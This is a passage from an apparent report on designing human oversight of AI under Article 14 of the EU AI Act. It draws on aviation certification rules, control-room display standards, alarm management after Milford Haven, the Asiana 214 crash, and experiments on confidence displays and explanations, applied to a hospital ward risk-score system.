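Some model errors leave a sign that the nurse could notice, such as a data feed that has stopped or a score that contradicts the patient's blood pressure. The provider's next task is to show her that sign in a form she can use and give her a way to act on it. Aviation has the most explicit rule for this, and nuclear control rooms have the most detailed guidance on screens, but both were written for machines whose behaviour a person can learn.

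### What the aircraft rule requires

In 2007 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs, added rule 25.1302 to its specifications for large aeroplanes. The rule and its official guidance appear in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed with *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), which removed the differences between the American and European requirements.

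The rule covers equipment that pilots use from their seats. The manufacturer must show that a trained crew can safely do their tasks with each piece of equipment, individually and in combination with everything else on the flight deck. The table compares the rule's main requirements with the closest parts of Article 14(4).

| Rule 25.1302 | Nearest part of Article 14(4) | Example on the ward |
|---|---|---|
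| Information is clear, unambiguous and suitably precise | (a) understand and monitor; (c) interpret the output | The screen says whether 0.8 is a probability or a rank |
| Behaviour is predictable and unambiguous | (a) understand what the system can and cannot do | The nurse knows what happens to a score when a blood test is missing |
| The crew can intervene in a way that suits the task | (d) disregard or override; (e) stop safely | She can suspend scoring on one ward without losing the others |
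| The crew can manage their own errors, as far as practicable | (b) remain aware of automation bias; (d) reverse an output | She can recover an alert she dismissed by mistake |

EASA's guidance explains these phrases in a way that is more useful to a designer than the Act's wording. Information is clear if the crew can perceive it correctly, understand it in the context of their task and act on it. It can be too precise as well as not precise enough, and too much precision can suggest that a task needs more exactness than it does. A score of 0.8134 may lead the nurse to rank one patient above another when the difference between their scores means nothing, and a few broad bands might serve her better.

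The manufacturer must work out which functions the crew should be able to intervene in, and under what conditions, and show that the crew can do so without compromising safety. A single off switch on the ward system might satisfy a literal reading of Article 14(4)(e), but if one ward's data feed failed, the nurse would have to choose between trusting bad scores and losing the scores of all 500 patients.

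The error requirement assumes that trained people acting in good faith will still make mistakes. EASA ranks the remedies roughly by preference, starting with designs that let the crew detect an error and recover from it. Next are designs that make the effects of an error evident while the aircraft can still land safely, followed by guards, confirmation steps and system logic. EASA also warns against putting so many guards on the engine shut-down controls that a crew could not shut an engine down in time. By the same reasoning, on the ward it is better to keep a dismissed alert visible and let the nurse restore it than to add an "Are you sure?" box, which a busy nurse will soon click without reading.

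The match with Article 14(4)(b) is the loosest in the table. The aircraft rule does not mention automation bias. It covers errors that arise from crews' interaction with equipment, including errors that the displayed information encourages, and it requires the design to help with them, so a manufacturer could not comply just by reminding pilots that they make mistakes. EASA adds that certifiers often inappropriately accepted designs known to contribute to error because they expected training to compensate. A provider that wants to satisfy the wider reading of paragraph 4(b) could therefore borrow the aviation requirement almost unchanged.

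An aircraft manufacturer agrees with EASA in advance how it will demonstrate compliance, and EASA applies more scrutiny the more novel, complex and integrated a feature is. For a new way of managing displays, EASA does not accept analysis alone and expects simulations of typical operations. Most AI providers have no such agreement with a regulator, but they can still use novelty, complexity and integration to decide which parts of an interface to test most thoroughly.

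### Perceiving, understanding, projecting

Designers need to know what the information on a screen is for, and the usual answer is situation awareness. The American engineer Mica Endsley defined it in 1995 as three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. The nurse perceives that a patient's blood pressure is 95, comprehends that this is low for a man whose pressure is normally 150, and projects that he will need a doctor within the hour.

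Each level depends on the one below. In 1996, Debra Jones and Endsley classified errors of situation awareness in pilots' incident reports. About three quarters were failures at the lowest level, perception, and very few were failures of projection alone. Sidney Dekker, an accident researcher, has objected that "loss of situation awareness" merely relabels the fact that people missed something that seems obvious afterwards. It is safer to use the three levels as a list of questions to ask about a display than as an explanation of an accident.

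In this scheme, a risk score is a projection, but the model provides it without the perceptions and understanding on which a nurse would base her own. If she sees only "0.8", she can accept or reject the score but cannot check it. Showing the blood pressure, its trend and the time of the last reading beside the score gives her the information she needs for the lower levels, perception and understanding.

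Control-room designers have turned the same idea into rules for screens. The NRC reviews a plant's displays and controls against NUREG-0700, a companion to its guide NUREG-0711. Among the general principles of NUREG-0700, last revised in 2020, are consistency, simplicity, feedback, tolerance of error and support for situation awareness, and hundreds of detailed guidelines follow from them. Three matter particularly for oversight of AI:

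- A display should distinguish what someone has commanded from what has actually happened, which the valve light at Three Mile Island failed to do.
- When a sensor or data link fails, the display should change in a way that shows the reading is invalid. It should not leave the last good value on the screen.
- Operators should be able to see the state of the whole plant at a glance and reach the details when they need them.

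ISO 11064, an international standard in seven parts, covers the whole control centre, including the arrangement of rooms and workstations, lighting and noise. Part 5 covers displays and controls. According to Part 1, designers should analyse tasks, involve users, build systems that tolerate errors and improve the design through repeated trials. The standard's wide scope matters for the ward desk because even an excellent alert screen is badly placed if it is behind the nurse and next to a ringing telephone.

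When automation does part of the work, operators must also keep track of what the automation is doing. The psychologist Earl Wiener reported in 1989 that pilots of the new computerised cockpits kept asking what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next. EASA's guidance now covers nearly the same questions, advising that displays for automated systems show what the crew entered, what the system is doing, what it is trying to do, what it will do next and when it changes state. The system should also alert the crew when it is near the limit of its authority or is operating abnormally.

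A British project on air traffic control shows how designers might apply this to AI. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes a simulated copy of UK airspace in which AI agents direct the traffic. Human controllers note their plan for each flight on a paper strip, and the simulation can print an agent's plan in the same format, so that controllers can judge it as they would a colleague's. How far ahead the printed plan extends depends on the agent. One that searches through possible routes may plan the whole flight through a sector, while one that follows rules may have only its next instruction to show. The ward model makes no plan, so its display can show what it is doing but not what it will do next.

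### Asiana 214

Trained crews lose track of automation mainly because of modes. A mode is a state that determines how a system responds to a given action or event, and mode confusion occurs when a person misjudges which mode the system is in or what that mode does. The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 is one of the best-documented cases, reconstructed by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

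On 6 July 2013 the Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in clear weather. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. The pilot flying was an experienced captain still training on the 777, with an instructor beside him and a third pilot observing.

Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the proper path. To descend faster, the pilot selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft towards whatever altitude the crew has set. The crew had already set 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so the automation put it into a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle by hand.

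In that mode, overriding the levers also switched the autothrottle, which had been controlling the aircraft's speed, into a mode called HOLD. In HOLD, the levers stayed where the pilot left them, nothing controlled speed automatically, and a protective function that usually restored thrust at low speed did not work. The pilots' main displays showed HOLD, but none of the three pilots noticed the change. The pilot flying told investigators he had expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft from getting too slow.

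At 500 feet the aircraft was flying at 137 knots, the right speed for landing, but it was still slowing down. The engines were at idle, and it was sinking at about 1,200 feet a minute when it needed to sink at about 700. Asiana's procedures required the crew to abandon an approach in that condition. The crew recognised that they were low and slow at about 200 feet, but tried to climb away only below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so. It struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

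The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the descent, unintentional switching off of speed control, failure to monitor the speed and late reaction. It said that a contributing factor was the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. Boeing had argued to the investigators that the aircraft worked as designed, and Asiana had argued that its logic was inconsistent. Both were right, and the pilot misunderstood what the autothrottle was designed to do.

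Boeing certified the 777 in 1995, long before rule 25.1302. The display of the word HOLD arguably met the rule's requirement for clear information, but the system's behavior was hard to predict. The effect of moving a lever depended on a mode selected moments earlier, and a protection that pilots had learned to expect was missing in one state. EASA's guidance recommends few modes, simple transitions between them and enough indication to make the crew aware of changes they did not command. Displaying HOLD clearly did not help a crew that misunderstood what it meant, and a provider should expect the same problem if users misunderstand a line on the ward screen that reads "reduced reliability".

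### A learned model has no list of modes

Boeing's autothrottle was complicated, but it had a finite number of modes. Engineers could list them all, and after the crash trainers could teach pilots the exception for HOLD. EASA requires predictable behaviour, meaning that crews can remember enough about how the system will respond in foreseeable circumstances to operate it safely. That requirement relies on the system having a finite set of modes. Crews can still be left uninformed, as when Boeing omitted the function behind the 737 MAX crashes from the pilots' manual, but the information exists and can be given to them.

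The software around the ward's model also has a list of states: scoring normally, scoring with old data, waiting for a feed or switched off. The provider can make each one as clear as the aircraft rule requires. Even when the software is scoring normally, however, the model may be reliable for most patients but poor for people with kidney failure, and its response to a rise in temperature may depend on a dozen other values. These variations don't give the nurse a set of states to learn, and even the developers may not know where the model's behaviour changes.

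EASA expects pilots to know only the parts of a system's behaviour that are relevant to their task, not its internal logic. Similarly, the nurse does not need to understand the model's arithmetic if she knows when its scores deserve less trust. Four substitutes are meant to show her when. The model has no modes, so in effect they create a few artificial ones, such as "rely on this score" and "check this one".

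The first is a stated operating range, with a signal when inputs leave it. Engineers in aviation call this range the operational design domain. For the ward, it might comprise adults, on general wards, with observations less than six hours old. Software can easily recognise that a child is outside this range. Unusual combinations of readings are harder to detect, because each reading may be common even if the combination never occurred in the training data. Checks that are too strict produce too many warnings. Suppose the system examines ten readings and treats the most extreme 1 percent of training values for each as out of range. If the readings varied independently, about 10 percent of ordinary patients, or 48 of the hospital's 500, would fail at least one check. Vital signs vary together, so the real number would be lower, but staff would soon stop noticing a warning that appeared for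 dozens of patients.

Providers can also display the model's confidence. A confidence figure beside a risk score is easily misunderstood, because a score of 0.1 is already a probability. The nurse would need to know whether the score is based on thousands of similar patients or on five, and many models do not compute that. In 2019 Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved that a common type of neural network becomes almost certain of its answer as nearly any input moves far enough from the training data. A confidence figure therefore needs a separate check on whether the input is familiar. It also needs calibration, so that cases given 80 percent confidence turn out right about 80 percent of the time. If the system marked the least confident 5 percent of its 12,000 daily scores for review, the nurse would receive one about every two and a half minutes.

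Input-quality indicators are more limited but more dependable. They show facts about the data, such as "blood pressure last measured at 21:40" or "two of seven readings missing", without estimating the model's reliability. The nurse can respond immediately by asking the ward for a new measurement. These indicators follow NUREG-0700's advice on failed sensors almost exactly, and they would have helped in every case where bad data caused the model's error.

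Explanations, the fourth substitute, are meant to show why the model produced an output, often by listing the readings that contributed most. A strange reason may expose a wrong score, but the list usually comes from a second calculation about the model, which may represent it poorly. Even if the list is accurate, the nurse must still judge whether those readings should have influenced the score.

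### Whether confidence displays and explanations help people reject wrong outputs

Experimenters have tested confidence displays and explanations extensively, and the results are less encouraging than the popularity of these displays suggests.

Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested confidence displays in an early and careful study, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020). They asked 72 people to predict from census data, with a model's help, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants who saw the model's confidence followed its predictions more when confidence was high and less when it was low, but their final decisions were no more accurate. The people and the model tended to struggle with the same cases, so when low confidence led participants to rely on their own judgment, that judgment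 was little better than the model's. A confidence display can improve decisions only if the overseer knows something the model doesn't, and on a hospital ward that may require being at the bedside rather than at a desk.

Expressing doubt in words can work somewhat better. Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), had 404 people answer medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine first expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with it less and got more questions right, though some over-reliance remained. Impersonal wording had a weaker effect.

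The most relevant test of explanations for the ward is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. They gave 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases with chest X-rays, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause of each patient's breathing failure. Participants were right 73.0 percent of the time without AI. Predictions from a normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations that highlighted the parts of the image behind the prediction.

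The researchers also used models with a deliberate flaw, one of which diagnosed pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The image explanations should have revealed the flaw, because they highlighted areas irrelevant to the disease, yet accuracy with them was still 9.1 points below the level without AI. The improvement of about 2 points could be due to chance. This is strong evidence against relying on image explanations to catch a biased model, although clinicians answering an online survey have less at stake and less information than they would on a ward.

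Explanations may even make matters worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions and judge the tone of reviews with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone when the display showed only the AI's confidence. Adding explanations brought no further gain and made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see the model's inner workings were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

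Explanations can, however, reduce reliance on bad advice when they make the advice easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. People accepted less bad advice when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the advice easy to check, for example by drawing the route so that a wrong one visibly ran through a wall. When checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, the explanation made no difference. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues with 308 people using a language model, explanations increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike, but people relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the system supplied sources.

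Across the wider literature, neither kind of display has reliably helped. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and showing explanations or confidence figures made no significant difference. The experiments varied greatly, so some of these displays may have helped and others done harm, even though their average effect was near zero.

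A provider should therefore choose displays by how quickly they let the overseer check an output against something independent of the model. On the ward, "oxygen saturation 88%, measured four minutes ago" beside a low score is a better explanation than a chart of the model's ten most influential variables, because the nurse can see that 88 percent is dangerous without knowing anything about the model. A confidence figure or explanation helps only with outputs that somebody looks at, and a provider should not count it as a risk control in its safety file until its own users have rejected wrong outputs more often with it than without it.

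### How EASA is extending its rules to AI

EASA has gone further than most regulators in adapting an existing human-factors rule to learned systems. Its March 2024 concept paper, the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, sorts AI by how much authority it has. AI assists a person at Level 1, cooperates or collaborates with one at Level 2, and operates with little or no human involvement at Level 3. EASA considers rule 25.1302 a valid starting point for Level 1 and a basis for further requirements at Level 2.

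Level 1A, the lowest level, covers AI that improves what a person perceives, such as a display that picks out nearby aircraft. EASA asks for no explanations at this level beyond what existing rules require, because it expects the user's work to stay the same. From Level 1B, where AI helps someone choose between options, the applicant must decide what explanation each output needs. Each explanation must be clear, timely, valid, suitably detailed, and relevant enough for the user to judge whether the output is appropriate. Two further objectives require that users receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to act, and that their training include procedures for responding when the monitoring of inputs or confidence raises a flag. A nurse would likewise need training in how to respond to a low-confidence warning for it to be of much use.

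Two parts of this scheme would transfer badly to the ward. An alert system looks like Level 1A because it points out patients as a traffic display points out aircraft. But if the hospital cuts its rounds after introducing the system, the work has changed, and EASA's reason for asking for nothing extra no longer applies. EASA also suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations, while users with low trust may want more. A design that followed these preferences would give the least detailed explanations to the people most prone to automation bias.

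Validity is the hardest of the objectives to demonstrate. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* proposes to establish it for the air traffic agents by having people assess the agents' planning. Controllers can say whether a displayed plan is sensible, but that doesn't show whether the agent will follow it. Developers could test this by comparing displayed plans with the agents' actions over many flights, but they can't make such a comparison for a list of reasons behind a single score.

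EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reported a three-month consultation and a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would add the general framework to the regulations for each branch of aviation. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the specifications would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be and would forbid safety-related systems from learning while in use. Developers would have to retrain them offline and introduce each new version as a controlled change. This would partly restore the old assumption that a machine behaves in use as it did in testing, although the traffic and weather it meets can still change. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter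 limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that systems whose workings nobody can understand or trace are unsuitable for critical tasks.

EASA is also moving over-reliance from its ethics assessment to its human-factors requirements, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from November 2025 by its representative David Waller. This makes reducing over-reliance a task for interface designers, which is close to the wider reading of Article 14(4)(b).

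None of this was final by autumn 2026. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, covering Level 3 and further AI techniques, and took comments until 12 August. In a conference paper that September, EASA still presented NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. It also wrote that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

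Aviation needs its own rules because Article 14 of the AI Act does not bind aircraft makers directly. The Act lists products covered by the EU's main aviation safety law in Section B of Annex I and applies only a few of its articles to them, not including Article 14. Instead, Article 108 amends the aviation law to require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into account when it makes rules about AI safety components. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. A cockpit system will therefore have to comply with aviation specifications written with Article 14 in mind, while Article 14 itself applies to the software an airline uses to rank job applicants.

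"Take into account" leaves room to depart from the text, and Level 3 may test how much. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the proposed third issue, EASA describes two ways to satisfy Article 14 without continuous human monitoring. With remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system signals that it needs help. With delegated oversight, an independent technical system does the monitoring instead of a person. Remote oversight has the same weakness as the ward nurse's position, since nobody intervenes if the system fails to signal. Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that natural persons can oversee the system. A second system might well be the better safeguard against silent errors, but a provider outside aviation could not use it to replace the human overseer.

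## Designing alarms that a person can act on

A good display helps only while the overseer is looking at it. The ward nurse spends much of her shift on the telephone, so the system needs an alarm to alert her when a patient's score rises. The process industries have the most complete method for deciding which alarms to install. They developed it after the 1994 explosion at Milford Haven.

### Milford Haven

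An electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven on the morning of 24 July 1994. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, found in its official 1997 report that the outlet valve of a process vessel had stuck closed while pumps kept filling it. Once the vessel was full, liquid hydrocarbon flowed through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which normally carries waste gas away to be burnt. A pipe there broke, releasing about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, and the cloud exploded about five hours after the storm first disrupted the plant. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

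HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that the control system showed a closed valve as open. No screen gave the operators an overview of the process, and they tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Alarms sounded throughout the five hours before the explosion. In the last eleven minutes, 275 alarms sounded, an average of one every 2.4 seconds, which was too fast to read or act on. The two operators also could not pick out the important alarms by their labels. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* notes that most of the plant's 2,040 alarms appeared as high priority, although many only gave information.

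HSE recommended that operators be able to tell safety-critical alarms from the rest, and that plants limit alarms to a number an operator can effectively monitor. It also recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant not depend on an operator responding to a control-system alarm. This last recommendation applies directly to human oversight of AI. A provider would go against it by designing a system in which a patient's survival depends on one nurse answering one alert.

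In 1998, a research report for HSE found that the problems at Milford Haven were widespread in industry. EEMUA's guide, EEMUA 191, followed a year later and drew heavily on that research. The International Society of Automation (ISA) turned the practice into an American standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009, and IEC adapted it as the international standard IEC 62682 in 2014.

### The life of an alarm

Both standards treat alarm management as a cycle that lasts as long as the plant runs, because alarm systems get worse when nobody maintains them. The stages below, each with an example from the ward, follow the order in IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the second edition of IEC 62682.

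1. **Philosophy.** The organisation writes down what counts as an alarm, how it will set priorities and who is responsible. The hospital and provider might agree that an alert always means "someone must see this patient".
2. **Identification.** Engineers collect possible alarms from hazard studies, incidents and operators' suggestions. The risk analysis of the ward system would suggest an alert for a stopped data feed as well as one for a high score.
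3. **Rationalisation.** A team examines each candidate, and justifies it or rejects it.
4. **Detailed design.** Designers settle the exact trigger, the sound, the wording and the place on the screen.
5. **Implementation.** Staff install and test the alarms, and train the people who will answer them.
6. **Operation.** Operators respond by following written procedures. They may "shelve" a troublesome alarm, which silences it for a limited time and then restores it.
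7. **Maintenance.** Technicians test alarms periodically and keep track of any that are out of service.
8. **Monitoring and assessment.** The organisation measures how many alarms each operator receives and which ones recur.
9. **Management of change.** Somebody has to approve and record every alteration. Retraining the ward model may alter every score alert at once, even if the threshold stays the same.
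10. **Audit.** Reviewers interview staff and compare practice with the philosophy.

An existing plant does not have to start at the first stage. In a diagram of the cycle from Rockwell Automation, a maker of control systems, a plant can also start by measuring its current alarms or auditing its procedures. A hospital that bought an alert system years ago could start by counting its alerts.

### Rationalisation

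The rationalisation stage removes unnecessary alarms. A message that a pump has started, for example, needs no response, so it belongs in a log or on a status display.

The team completes a record for every alarm that remains. The safety consultancy exida reduces this record to four entries: the cause, the consequence if nobody acts, the corrective action and the time available to respond. ISA's *Alarm Identification and Rationalization* (2016), a technical report that explains this part of the standard, adds the setpoint, the value that triggers the alarm.

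Suppose a refinery team is designing a high-level alarm for a vessel like the one at Milford Haven. The likely cause is a closed outlet valve. If nobody acts, the vessel overfills into the flare line. The operator should cut the feed, and needs 15 minutes to notice the alarm, confirm the level, act and see the level stop rising. If the level can rise by 2 percentage points a minute, it can rise by 30 points in that time, so the alarm must sound at 70 percent full or lower. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states the principle that operators must have time to carry out their defined response before the condition escalates. Setting the alarm at 50 percent would give the operator more time but might trigger it during normal operation.

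The team then sets a priority, usually based on the severity of the consequence and the time available to respond. Finally, it removes the alarms it has rejected, a step that IEC covers in a separate clause.

This takes a lot of work in a plant with thousands of alarms. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) therefore suggests that an existing plant may begin with its "bad actors", the alarms that repeat most often for no good reason. If most alarms have the wrong priority, however, correcting them one at a time can make matters worse, and the plant needs a full review. The guidance also describes how to predict the effect of the changes by working out which of the past month's or year's alarms would still have sounded. An AI provider can do this easily by replaying stored patient records through a proposed alert rule before any nurse hears the result.

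### How many alarms one person can handle

IChemE Safety Centre has collected the main benchmarks from EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682.

| Measure, for each operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Share of alarms at each priority | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | No figure given |

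An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can effectively manage. A flood is usually said to start above ten alarms in ten minutes and end below five, but these figures illustrate the definition and are not part of it. The targets in the table are fairly standard, but the limits for poor performance vary. In a similar table, Emerson, another maker of control systems, calls for action only above three alarms per ten minutes or 5 percent of time in flood.

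According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, these figures are based largely on the practical experience of the companies whose staff sat on the committees. In one later experiment, reported in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010), 39 volunteers ran a simulated pipeline. They handled alarms much worse when the rate rose from ten to twenty per ten minutes, and they responded faster when the display grouped alarms by priority than when it listed them by time.

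The volunteers were students, so a second experiment, *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, used working pipeline operators in one-hour sessions. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, a Chemical Processing article by two people involved in the research, reports that the operators spent 19 seconds on each alarm at 15 per ten minutes and almost 26 seconds at 30. Thirty alarms at that pace take about thirteen minutes to handle, so a queue formed. The professionals were no faster than the students at ten alarms per ten minutes but about twice as fast at twenty. A provider that tests its interface only at low alarm rates could therefore miss most of the difference between a novice and an expert.

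The article calls the published targets conservative, which is fair for floods. The experiments provide less evidence about the long-run average of one alarm per ten minutes. IChemE Safety Centre justifies that figure by the time an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover, whereas the simulations measured how quickly people dealt with each alarm. The operators in the simulations also had no other tasks, and the article warns that alarm rates mean little unless one knows the rest of the workload. Real plants often exceed the target. A study of 37 consoles found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation.

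Cutting the number of alarms does not always help. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues reviewed published attempts and concluded that they had worked less well than expected, apparently because they deprived operators of information. In their own experiment, how well people detected important alarms depended on how fast alarms arrived, but not on whether the important ones made up 2, 6 or 10 percent of the total. That range is narrow, and a short experiment cannot show how months of false alarms affect someone's trust. Still, these findings are a reason to move filtered-out alarms to a display where operators can look them up.

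At the target rate, the ward desk would receive 144 alerts a day. The nurse also has other work, so her limit is probably lower. The IChemE Safety Centre says that other industries must recalibrate the benchmarks. Under one benchmark, the ten most frequent alarms should make up less than 1 percent of the total, which is possible only if more than 1,000 different alarms sound. This benchmark would make no sense on the ward, because in a system with three kinds of alert, those three always make up 100 percent of the total.

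### How cockpits rank and suppress alerts

Aircraft designers rank alerts by how soon the crew must know and act. Under EASA's rule CS 25.1322, a warning is for a condition that needs immediate awareness and response, such as an engine fire. A caution needs immediate awareness but a later response. An advisory needs awareness and may need a later response. Warnings are red, cautions are amber or yellow, and both must reach the crew through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing.

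The rule also requires manufacturers to prevent unnecessary alerts and minimise the effects of false ones. One way they do this is to hold back many alerts during take-off, from about 80 knots until the aircraft has climbed away, because a pilot who tries to stop at high speed for a minor fault may run off the runway. Where crews can silence a faulty alert, the control must be hard to operate by habit, and the flight deck must show clearly that the alert is off. A system on the ward could similarly hold back low-priority alerts while the nurse handles an emergency, and show how many are waiting.

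Ranking alarms has limits when many things go wrong at once. In November 2010 an engine burst on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, and damaged many other systems. Even with five pilots on the flight deck, the crew needed about 50 minutes to work through the resulting messages and procedures. They landed safely, partly because the aircraft remained controllable long enough.

A learned score fits the cockpit ranking poorly because it measures how likely deterioration is, not how soon someone must act. A patient with a score of 0.9 may be declining over a day, while one with 0.6 may stop breathing within minutes. If the provider colours the first patient's alarm red and the second's amber, the alarms direct staff to the wrong bed first.

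### How hospitals came to suffer alarm fatigue

Medical devices also have a standard for ranking alarms. IEC 60601-1-8, first published in 2003, requires manufacturers to set an alarm's priority by how bad the harm could be if nobody responds and how quickly it could develop. A condition that could soon kill is high priority, while one that could cause only minor injury after some delay may need no alarm.

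The method is sensible for one device. But a patient may be attached to a monitor, a ventilator and several pumps from different manufacturers, and IEC 60601-1-8 sets no limit on the total number of alarms a nurse receives. Manufacturers also have good reason to risk a false alarm rather than miss a fatal emergency. The result is alarm fatigue, in which staff hear so many alarms that they respond slowly or not at all.

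In a study published in 2014, Barbara Drew and colleagues counted the alarms from patient monitors in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days, most of them silent. The audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about 1.3 every ten minutes. A nurse with two patients therefore had about 2.6 every ten minutes, more than the industrial maximum of two. The researchers also checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89 percent were false.

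False alarms probably change how staff behave. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and reported in 2015 that 99 percent of the patient alarms on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had received more such alarms in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so busy periods may explain part of the delay. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. Hospitals reported these voluntarily, so the true number was probably higher.

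Attempts to reduce alarms have had mixed results. A cardiac unit at Boston Medical Center cut its audible alarms by 89 percent, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000. Staff in effect rationalised the alarms by widening the heart-rate limits and abolishing a class of alarm that reset itself without a response. Where such an alarm mattered, they upgraded it to one that a nurse had to answer. The hospital reported no harm to patients, but a short trial on one unit could easily miss a rare death. In a later randomised trial by Bonafide and colleagues, staff used daily safety meetings to discuss the patients with the most alarms. Alarms fell for those patients, but there was no clear reduction across whole units.

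The Boston staff could widen a heart-rate limit because they knew what a heart rate of 125 meant. They would have found it harder to judge whether to raise the limit on a risk score from 0.7 to 0.8.

### A record for the ward alert

A rationalisation team at the hospital might fill in the record as follows for two of the ward system's alerts, one about the software and one about a patient.

| Entry | "No data from Ward 6" | "High deterioration score" |
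|---|---|---|
| Cause | Failed network link or interface | Not stated: infection, bleeding, heart failure, a blood result filed under the wrong patient |
| Consequence if nobody acts | Ward 6 patients go unscored | Intensive care or death for some patients, nothing for others |
| Response | Ask the ward to check patients by hand; call a technician | "Assess the patient" |
| Time limit | One hour, when the next scores are due | Not stated |
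| Priority | Medium | High, if the worst case decides |
| Alert ends when | Data arrive again | The score falls, for whatever reason |

The first alert would pass any refinery's review. The second does not identify a cause, so the team cannot specify a treatment. Fluids, for example, may save a patient with sepsis but harm one with heart failure. A strict reviewer would remove a control-room alarm that indicated only that something may be wrong in the plant.

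HSE's principles are slightly less strict, since they allow an alarm to call for timely "assessment or action". The alert can therefore stay if the team turns "assess the patient" into a definite task. For example, the nurse calls the ward within five minutes, a ward nurse takes a full set of observations within fifteen, and a doctor comes if any observation crosses an agreed limit. The hospital, rather than the model, sets these times. The provider still has to check that they are short enough to help the patient and long enough for the staff to meet.

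Priority is harder to repair. Every high score could mean death, so every alert is high priority under the logic of IEC 60601-1-8, and the nurse is left with a list as uninformative as the one at Milford Haven. The provider could divide the alert by the patient's latest readings:

- A high score with blood oxygen below 90 percent needs someone at the bedside at once.
- A high score with a rising temperature and falling blood pressure suggests sepsis and could start the hospital's sepsis procedure.
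- A high score with no abnormal reading needs a new set of observations.

The first two alerts have a likely cause and a specific response, so the team can complete most of their records. The model may be most valuable in the last case, since no simple rule would have picked out that patient, but the nurse also has the least reason to believe the alert. An explanation of the score might suggest where to look, but it would not supply a reliable cause.

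A score that hovers around the threshold will set off an alert one hour, clear it the next and set it off again. Process engineers call this a chattering alarm and prevent it with a deadband, a gap between the value that starts an alarm and the value that ends it. The ward system could raise an alert at 0.8 and clear it only below 0.7. It should not clear an alert that nobody has answered, because a lower score does not prove that the patient has recovered.

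For alerts from a learned model, the record also needs to include the share that prove correct, which control-room records lack. A high-level alarm on a vessel is usually either right or caused by a faulty sensor, which a technician can repair. A risk score will raise false alerts even when everything works, and their number depends on the threshold and on how rare deterioration is. If nine in ten of the unexplained alerts are false, the team may still decide that each one justifies a new set of observations, but it would not send a doctor urgently each time.

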